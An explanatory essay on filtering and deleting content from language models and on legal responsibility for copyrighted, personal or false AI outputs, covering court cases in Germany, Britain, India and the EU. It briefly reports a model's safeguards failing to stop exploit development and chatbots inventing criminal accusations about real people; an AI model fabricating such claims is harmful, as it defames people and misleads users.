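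In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied a form of data filtering to a very large model. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
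|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But training had raised its score 57 points above Kimi K3's, and the released model kept about five sixths of that gain.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that hacking ability rose steadily as Moonshot expanded the later stages of training, though the company had not set out to train a hacking model. Moonshot traced the increase to security-related text in its general data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for solving problems. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

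The comparison is useful because developers rarely publish a model's scores both with and without some of the training data removed. However, it does not test removing hacking from all the training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so its weights started with whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security.

Moonshot justifies releasing Kimi K3 partly by saying that it remains behind the best closed models. But 81% is not a low score, and Maier points out that anyone can download the weights. Moonshot can't rely on refusals to prevent misuse either. NIST, the US standards agency, published tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart in which the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

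### Why facts may be easier to filter than skills

The details of how a particular virus spreads may appear in only a few thousand specialised papers, and a model that never reads those papers has little else to learn the details from. Finding a flaw in a program requires reading code, guessing what might go wrong, and testing the guess. Programmers do the same things when they fix bugs, so a model can learn them from millions of harmless documents and exercises. A developer who removed all of that material would no longer have a useful programming model.

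The tests also differ in what the model receives. Each task in Moonshot's test comes with the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, so the context already contains much of the specific information. This makes Moonshot's test closer to O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test, where filtering had little effect, than to their closed-book test.

O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, which are tendencies such as using abusive language or complying with harmful requests. Earlier studies found that models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive. A model may even need to have seen abuse to recognise and avoid it.

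This explanation is plausible, but the evidence about facts and skills comes from very different experiments. The experiment on facts filtered documents from the start of training, in a model with 6.9 billion weights. The experiment on skills removed data from the later training of a model with about three trillion. A fairer comparison would apply one filter from the start and test the same model on both facts and practical tasks. Biological work also involves skills, such as working out why an experiment failed, that multiple-choice questions measure poorly. Filtering might therefore reduce a model's practical help with biology by less than the WMDP scores suggest.

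### Keeping text in a searchable store

Filtering permanently prevents the model from using the removed text, even for good purposes. A nearest-neighbour language model avoids this by keeping text in a datastore that the model consults for every token it predicts. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) build the datastore by running a trained model over a collection of text. For each token, they store the token itself and the model's hidden state just before it.

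When the model later has to predict a token, the software finds the stored hidden states closest to the current one. Each of these neighbours votes for the token that followed it, with a weight of *e* to the power of minus its distance. The software then mixes the votes with the model's own prediction:

p(token) = λ × p(token from neighbours) + (1 − λ) × p(token from the model)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the datastore counts. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 0.25 worked best when the datastore held the model's own training text, and 0.65 when it held a different kind of text.

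As a made-up example, suppose the text so far is "Claude Shannon was born in", and the model alone gives "1916" a probability of 10%. The software finds three neighbours:

| Stored text | Next token | Distance | Weight | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The mathematician Claude Shannon was born in" | 1916 | 1 | 0.37 | 67% |
| "Shannon, the founder of information theory, was born in" | 1916 | 2 | 0.14 | 24% |
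| "Alan Turing was born in" | 1912 | 3 | 0.05 | 9% |

The neighbours give "1916" a probability of 91%. With λ = 0.25, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.10, or about 30%. If someone deletes the two entries about Shannon and no other neighbour supports "1916", the first term becomes zero and the probability falls to 7.5%.

That 7.5% comes from the weights. If the model trained on a biography of Shannon, deleting the biography from the datastore removes only part of its effect. Khandelwal and colleagues were trying to improve prediction, not to make deletion possible. In their first experiment, the datastore held the same Wikipedia text that the model had trained on, so deleting an entry could not have removed all of the text's influence.

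They measured prediction by perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59. Training on about three billion tokens lowered that to 15.17, but adding those tokens to the first model's datastore lowered it further, to 13.73.

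*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) points out that mixing improves the prediction of a token only if the neighbours give it a higher probability than the model does. The datastore is also large. Khandelwal and colleagues compressed each hidden state to 64 bytes, but three billion tokens still took over 180 gigabytes, compared with about one gigabyte for the model's 247 million weights. At the same rate, a trillion tokens would need 64 terabytes, and the system would have to search that datastore for every token it wrote.

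### SILO: training on some texts and storing the others

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.3 billion weights only on text that carries little legal risk, such as court decisions, books out of copyright and code with permissive licences. They put copyrighted books, news and private emails only in the datastore, where they could be deleted.

If the owner of a book asks for its removal, the operator can delete the book's entries without retraining, and those entries can't affect any later prediction. The operator can also see which entries contributed to each prediction, without the approximations that researchers use to trace an answer through the weights.

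The guarantee covers only the entries the operator deletes. Quotations from the book may remain in reviews elsewhere in the datastore, and the low-risk training data may contain some too. Min and colleagues warn that licence labels can be wrong, and did not remove personal information from the training data. The model could also infer some of a deleted text's content.

The table gives perplexities for the main SILO model and for Pythia, a model of similar size that trained mostly on higher-risk text.

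| Text | SILO weights alone | SILO with datastore | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Average of eight kinds | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, the datastore closed about 90% of the gap with Pythia. That average includes large wins on news, emails and clinical notes, but on books, which are at the centre of many copyright disputes, the datastore closed only 28% of the gap. Each test also used a datastore of the same kind of text, such as news for predicting news, and a single datastore for everything might do worse. Adding a datastore to Pythia improved it too.

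Retrieval-augmented generation allows the same kind of deletion but closed only 27% of the gap. However, it is faster, takes less memory and works with models whose internal calculations are secret.

### FlexOlmo: weights that can be detached

A datastore helps a model predict text, but the model doesn't learn from it. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) instead lets each dataset owner train a separate block of weights. It uses a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each token.

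The process starts with a model trained on public text. Each data owner takes a copy, freezes its weights, adds a new expert, and trains only that expert and its router entry on the private data. Because every owner trains with the same frozen model, the experts can work together afterwards without joint training. The owners share their finished experts but not their data.

To remove a dataset, the operator deletes its expert and the matching router entry. No other weights were trained on that data, so deleting these removes its influence from the model. Deletion requires no further training and gives a much stronger guarantee than unlearning usually can.

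The guarantee depends on the datasets not overlapping. Shi and colleagues designed theirs that way, but on the real web, a news article may also be in the public text or in another owner's collection. An optional last step could also leave a slight trace of the private data, because it adjusts the whole router using public documents chosen for their resemblance to that data. The design also removes a whole dataset at a time, so if one patient asks a hospital to delete their records, the hospital has to retrain its expert without them.

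The researchers tested experts for seven kinds of text, including news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts. Across 31 tasks, the combined model did 41% better on average, in relative terms, than the public model alone. Removing every expert would leave only the public model. Shi and colleagues report that their design also beat a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation, so keeping the datasets separate did not seem to reduce performance. But the largest version has 37 billion weights, 20 billion active for each token, so it takes considerably more computation to run than the public model.

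### Prototypes can be switched off

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, make a model's predictions easier to trace without separating its training data. An ordinary model calculates a final hidden state and converts it into a score for every possible next token. Their design, PRISM, first expresses most of that hidden state as a sum of a few prototypes, which are learned patterns that each resemble a group of similar passages in the training data:

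token scores = contribution of prototype 1 + contribution of prototype 2 + … + residual

The residual is whatever the prototypes don't account for. In one example, a children's story says that something broken "can be fixed with a little ___", and the model's candidates for the blank include "help", "glue" and "patience". A researcher can see which prototypes raised each word's score and which training passages those prototypes resemble. Switching a prototype off removes its contribution immediately, without further training.

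Ley and colleagues report that this can remove unwanted behaviour without measurably reducing text quality. Models with 130 million to 1.6 billion weights either did better than comparable ordinary models or came within 2.5 percentage points of them.

But switching off a prototype does not delete any training data. The rest of the network, which calculates the hidden state, was trained on all the documents, and the residual and the other prototypes may still carry information from the passages that the prototype represents. Each prototype also represents a pattern shared by many passages, so it does not correspond to one author's work or one person's records. Switching one off is therefore suppression, as the previous section defines it, though a developer can see more of what is being suppressed.

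### Deletion and published copies

SILO and FlexOlmo allow deletion only while the operator controls every copy. If a developer publishes a datastore or an expert, people who have downloaded it can keep using it after the developer deletes it. Both designs therefore suit a hosted service that has to respond to removal requests. For hazardous knowledge in a model with public weights, filtering the training data is more useful because the downloaded copy never contained most of that knowledge.

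## Does responsibility for an output depend on where its content came from?

A chatbot may repeat a songwriter's lyrics, copy a news article or falsely accuse someone of a crime. Whom the injured person holds responsible, and for what, can depend on whether the words came from the model's weights, from a page the system had just fetched, or from no source at all. Most court rulings on this are recent, and many are provisional or under appeal.

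### Do the weights contain the songs?

Copyright gives the owner of a work control over copies of it. If a model's weights contain a copy of a song, the developer may infringe copyright just by storing the model, even if nobody asks for the song. If the weights don't contain a copy, the owner can object only to the copies the developer made for training or to the model's outputs.

On November 11, 2025, the Regional Court of Munich ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, against two OpenAI companies. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics of nine well-known German authors in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models reflect patterns from the whole training set and don't store particular texts. It also argued that users were responsible for the outputs because they wrote the prompts.

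The judges compared the lyrics with the outputs and concluded that such long and complex texts could not match by coincidence. They left open how memorisation works, because the decisive fact to them was that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model". The model represents the lyrics as probabilities, but this made no difference, because a work can count as copied even if people need a device to perceive it, as with a film on a DVD.

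Under certain conditions, EU law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts to find patterns, without the owner's permission. The Munich court held that this exception covers learning grammar or common phrases from lyrics, but not storing the lyrics in full. The ruling is under appeal.

The same court ruled for GEMA again on July 31, 2026, this time against Suno, whose model generates music. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), the case concerned six compositions, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". GEMA's prompts gave a title, lyrics and a musical style, so the tune had to come from the model. The court found that the model had memorised the compositions and that storing the model on German servers infringed copyright. The Freelance reported in *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) that the judges compared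 the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which lose some detail but are still copies.

GEMA ran its prompts between 4 and 176 times each and submitted the most similar results. If only 2% of a model's outputs resembled a song, 176 attempts would still have a 97% chance of producing at least one that did. A selected match can therefore show that a model can produce a tune, but not how often it does. In August 2026, the Suno judgment could still be appealed.

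### Why the size of the weights doesn't settle it

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in a suit by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge accepted expert evidence that the model's weights, at 3.44 gigabytes, could not store all the training images, which took up about 220 terabytes.

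The images were thus about 64,000 times larger than the weights. The dataset, LAION-5B, has roughly five billion images, so dividing the weights equally among them would give each image less than six bits. But a model can store some items more fully than others. Llama 3.1 70B stored *Harry Potter* almost completely and *Sandman Slim* hardly at all. The weights are too small to hold a copy of every image, but a photograph compressed to 34 kilobytes would take up only a hundred-thousandth of them, so we can't tell from their size whether the model stores a particular image.

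Besides size, the judge considered memorisation. She accepted that image models can memorise, for example when the same watermark appears on many training images, but found "no evidence of any Copyright Work having been 'memorized'". The law firm Burges Salmon notes in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty had not claimed the model stored copies. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" because making the weights in Britain would have infringed copyright. The judge replied that something can't be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy.

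The London and Munich rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the Munich court had outputs that matched the lyrics, while the London court had no comparable evidence about any of Getty's pictures.

Getty appealed, and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on November 10, 2026. If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy because of how the developer trained it, even if nobody can extract a picture from it. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that this would apply to weights downloaded into Britain, but presumably not to a model that British users access on a foreign server. Liability would then depend on where the weights are rather than what they contain.

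### When is a work easy enough to extract?

As of July 2026, no American court had decided whether a model can be a copy of a work in its training data. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that courts will apply a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI companies in copyright cases, though he had no clients when the article appeared. Cooper is a computer scientist who has led much of the research on extracting books.

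American law requires a copy to be "fixed", meaning stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce the work for more than a moment. Lemley and Cooper apply that requirement as follows:

| What happens when someone tries to extract the work | Does the model contain a copy? |
|---|---|
| It comes out reliably from a short prompt, like *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B | Probably |
| It comes out only after hundreds or thousands of attempts | Probably not |
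| It does not come out with current methods, like *Sandman Slim* from the same model | No |

The hardest case is a work that comes out once in about 1,000 attempts. The other 999 attempts produce different texts, and it would be strange to say that the model stores them all. Lemley and Cooper compare this with Microsoft Word, which people can use to type any novel, but which doesn't contain those novels because the user has to put the text in. They tentatively conclude that a work that takes thousands of attempts comes into existence when the model generates it.

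They also give a good reason to doubt this. Each of the other 999 texts may have a probability of only one in 100 million, so they would hardly ever appear again, while the memorised passage would appear about once in every 1,000 attempts. Beam search, a decoding method that looks for the most probable sequence as a whole, might even return that passage every time. Whether extraction is "straightforward" can therefore depend on the software as well as the weights. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer for a given model can also change as researchers find better methods.

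*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) treats a model as a copy of a work only if the model's probability of producing that work is high enough to rule out coincidence. The paper also discusses a stricter rule, under which any chance of producing the work would be enough. That rule would make a model a copy of almost any text, including books that nobody has written yet, because models give almost every text a tiny probability.

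Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) that extraction does not necessarily show that a model contains a copy. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a scan of brain activity, where the recognisable picture appears only after a separate step. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction has no such step, because the model itself writes the text. This reply is convincing for *Harry Potter*, because a few characters of opening text were enough to produce a whole book and could not have supplied its contents.

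If a model contains a copy of a work, each new copy of the weights is also a copy of that work. A developer that publishes its weights could therefore face more claims than one that keeps them on its own servers, though Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason for the difference. Courts can order infringing copies destroyed, and removing one book from a finished model is hard. The developer might still have a defence. American courts have so far mostly treated training language models as fair use, which is copying that the law permits without the owner's consent, and they might extend this to copies in the weights. They might also regard a copy as trivial if filters make it very hard to extract.

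Under the functional test, the result depends on the book. When Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta, their expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from their books. The judge concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books. The owner of the *Harry Potter* copyright would have had much stronger evidence.

### ANI v OpenAI: articles newer than the training data

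The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in India, claiming that ChatGPT had memorised its articles and was repeating them. On July 24, 2026, the Delhi High Court (2026) refused to order OpenAI to stop using ANI's articles while the case continues. Conventus Law's *Delhi High Court Examines Fair Dealing In Generative AI Training* explains that the models had training cut-offs of April 2022 and April 2024, but ANI's examples came from August and September 2024. The judge therefore thought ChatGPT had more likely fetched the articles from the web.

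To show memorisation, ANI would need articles from before the cut-offs and a test with search switched off. The court accepted that verbatim memorisation can happen and that reproducing memorised text would infringe copyright, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq.

ANI had not included a claim about retrieval in its written case, so the court did not decide whether showing retrieved content infringes copyright. LiveLaw's *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* points out that Indian law gives copyright owners a separate right to communicate their work to the public. An owner suing under that right doesn't have to prove that anyone stored the work, so the claim could succeed even if the model had memorised nothing.

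ANI's examples were also weak as evidence of copying. In one, ChatGPT summarised an interview with an Indian athlete's mother after the 2024 Olympics, mostly in different words. When ANI asked for the exact words, ChatGPT gave part of a quotation and added its own explanation. The judge thought ANI had written this prompt to get a particular answer. He also noted that copyright in a speech normally belongs to the speaker, so ANI might not own the quotation in its article.

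The court separately considered the copies OpenAI made for training. It held that storing articles electronically counts as reproduction even if the storage is temporary, but that Indian law probably permits it here as fair dealing for research. These findings are provisional, and the main case is undecided. ANI has appealed, and the hearing is listed for September 8, 2026, according to Bar and Bench's *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief*.

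### Like Company v Google: different rules for training and retrieval

Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, sued Google over both training and retrieval. It claimed that Google had trained Gemini models on the company's articles and that the Gemini chatbot had reproduced them for users in 2023 and 2024. A court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret EU law. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court's judges, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. The judges don't have to follow it and have not yet ruled.

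*Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026) advises the Court of Justice not to answer the questions about training, because there is no evidence that Google used these articles to train Gemini, and because the publishers' right at issue covers only online uses of articles, which do not include training. The opinion adds that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. This could be consistent with the Munich rulings if courts distinguish between analysing texts during training and lastingly storing recognisable works in the weights.

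Retrieval, in his view, is an online use that can infringe the publishers' right. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the two factors he considers:

1. Whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall.
2. Whether the answer only gives facts from the article or recognisably reuses its wording, so that the user no longer needs to read the original.

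Suppose an article reports that a town council has approved a bridge costing €12 million. A chatbot that fetches the open page and states the decision and price in its own words has used only facts, which nobody owns. If it instead repeats the reporter's account almost paragraph by paragraph, its answer is a substitute for the article.

Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. A company that advertises its chatbot as a way to read the news without visiting news sites would probably be responsible on the first ground. The provider of a general assistant that occasionally copies too much could avoid responsibility by detecting and shortening those answers.

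### Does a model hold personal data?

Data-protection law raises a similar question about the weights. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. That person can ask an organisation to correct the information and sometimes to delete it. If a model's weights hold personal data, those rights may apply to the model.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models do not store personal data. It reasoned that training breaks texts into tokens and converts them into numerical relationships, so the model has no record of a person that anyone could look up. It added that a correct personal detail in an output does not prove memorisation, because the model may have produced it by coincidence. On this view, people can make requests about the system's inputs and outputs, but not about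 the model.

The argument about tokens can't be enough, because training also broke *Harry Potter* into tokens. Coincidence explains some details better than others. A model could easily guess that someone with a Spanish name speaks Spanish, but it is very unlikely to guess a ten-digit phone number.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position in December 2024 in Opinion 28/2024. It said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data, or that a user could obtain such data through ordinary queries, even by accident. Authorities should consider every method someone is reasonably likely to use.

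This test is stricter than Lemley and Cooper's test for copyright. Suppose a model reveals a person's private phone number once in 1,000 attempts. Lemley and Cooper would probably say that the model contains no copy. But a simple program that made 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of seeing the number, so the risk is hard to call insignificant. A stricter test makes sense because a single disclosure can harm the person permanently.

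The Board also considered models that a developer has trained unlawfully on personal data. If the model still holds the data, another company should appropriately check how the model was developed before using it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, although it still covers any new personal data that the system handles. Authorities can impose fines and order the deletion of unlawfully used data. In serious cases, they can order the developer to delete the whole model if that is proportionate.

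### What would erasure or correction require?

Suppose a chatbot gives out someone's old home address. The address might be in the training data, the weights, the retrieval corpus and a public web page, and deleting it from one doesn't remove it from the others.

If the chatbot gets the address from its corpus, the operator can delete the document that contains it or stop the search from returning that document. In the *Google Spain* case of 2014, the Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove a page from the results for a person's name even when the publisher can lawfully keep it online. The same reasoning could require the operator to remove the address from the chatbot's search results, since the search tool also gathers scattered information about a person in response to their name.

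If the weights hold the address, the developer can retrain the model without it, try to make the model unlearn it, or block it in outputs. The Hamburg authority's view is that the model holds no personal data, so blocking may be enough. On the Board's view, blocking may be enough if nobody is reasonably likely to get around it, but that will be difficult to show for published weights.

Correcting information can be harder than deleting it because the model has to give the right answer afterwards. In April 2024, the privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking everything else ChatGPT might say about that person.

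Retrieval partly solves the problem. If the system fetches a page with the right date, the model will usually use that date, but it may give the wrong one again when the search fails or someone uses the model without search.

### False statements with no source

A birth date in a model's output may be wrong because a training document was wrong or because the model guessed. If it guessed, there is no document to correct and perhaps no stored statement to delete. The output can still be personal data, because the GDPR covers information about an identifiable person even when it is false.

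In March 2025, noyb supported a complaint by a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for it. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web for people's names and no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. But if the model had put the story together from common features of crime reports, deleting all the text about him might not have prevented it.

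Outside data protection, the usual claim over a false accusation is defamation. In May 2025, a court in the American state of Georgia decided *Walters v. OpenAI*, which began when a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit. ChatGPT summarised the complaint accurately when he pasted in sections of its text. When he gave it only a link, it first replied that it could not open the page. Later, still without the text to draw on, it invented a summary that falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement.

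Walters lost his case against OpenAI. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and its earlier statement that it could not read the page. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he was harmed, since the journalist soon realised the accusation was false and did not publish it. The result might have been different if the user had believed the accusation or an employer had acted on it.

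The lack of a source could also weaken a provider's legal defense. Section 230, a US law, generally protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a chatbot quotes a defamatory web page, its provider can at least argue that this protection applies. That argument is much weaker when the model invents the accusation, because nobody else provided it.

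A system can also attribute an invented statement to a real organisation. According to the law firm CMS, ANI claims that ChatGPT has given false information and named ANI as the source. In the Munich case, the court rejected a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. In both cases, the error harms the supposed source, which could not have prevented it by correcting its own texts.

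### Who should be responsible?

An output can involve the developer that trained the model, the deployer that offers the model to the public, the source of the content, and the user who made the request. The table gives the main reason for holding each of them responsible in four situations.

| What happened | Developer | Deployer | Source | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats a memorised song | Chose the training data and could test for memorisation | Offers the service and can filter its outputs | None, since the songwriter is the victim | Bypassed safeguards to get the song |
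| The system copies a fetched article | Trained the model to quote too much | Runs the search and can limit quotation | None, since the publisher is the victim | Asked for the full text |
| The system repeats a false claim from a web page | Trained the model to trust weak sources | Could check sources or remove the page | Published the claim | Repeated it without checking |
| The model invents a claim about someone | Trained a model that guesses | Offers it for questions about people | None exists | Published it despite warnings |

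The Munich court held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data, was responsible for the model's design, and operated the service. In the Suno case, the court also denied the company the EU-law protection for services that merely store other people's content. Szpunar reached a similar result for retrieval, though for different reasons. In these European cases, a provider can be responsible whether the content came from the weights or from a fetched page. The origin matters more in determining which right the provider infringed and which exceptions it can use.

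OpenAI, Suno and Google all develop their own models and offer them to the public, so the courts did not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer. Suppose a German travel company runs a chatbot on weights it downloaded from another company, and those weights contain song lyrics. On the Munich court's reasoning, the travel company might infringe copyright just by storing the weights, though it has no way to search the training data and may never have seen the lyrics. The developer chose the data, but once it has published the weights, it can't filter the chatbot's outputs. It would be reasonable to require the travel company to block the lyrics once it knows about them, and to require the developer to pay for most of the harm caused by training on them. The European Data Protection Board seems to divide responsibility in a similar way, since it requires deployers to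 make an appropriate check instead of assuming that the developer trained the model lawfully.

Users can more plausibly claim innocence when their prompts are simple. The Munich court relied on this in both GEMA cases, and the Delhi court gave less weight to an answer that ANI had pressed ChatGPT to produce. Someone who bypasses safeguards to obtain a novel, or who publishes an accusation without checking it, bears some responsibility for the result. But if storing the novel in the model's weights is itself an infringement, the developer is responsible for that however hard the user worked to extract it, because the user did not put it there.

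Holding the source responsible makes sense only when it published something false or unlawful. The Delhi court noted that ANI could have blocked OpenAI's crawler but had not. That is relevant to whether ANI acted to limit its losses, but leaving a website open does not mean agreeing to let others republish it. A publisher that blocks every crawler to protect its content also disappears from search results.

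Providers can't check every answer to every user, as they object, and this is a reason to judge them partly by their precautions, as under Szpunar's second condition. But they are better placed than anyone else to test for memorisation, limit quotations and respond to complaints. Their objection is also weaker for an error they already know about, such as a false accusation that the victim has reported.

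Providers also have most of the evidence about where an answer came from. ANI had to choose its claim before it could find out whether ChatGPT had reproduced its articles from training or fetched them, and it chose wrongly. OpenAI could have checked the system's search records, if it had kept them. A court could reduce this problem by letting a claimant plead both possibilities and requiring the provider to disclose whether the system searched, which pages it fetched and what it put in the model's context. The court could then tell whether the model had access to a page when it answered, though not whether it used the page.
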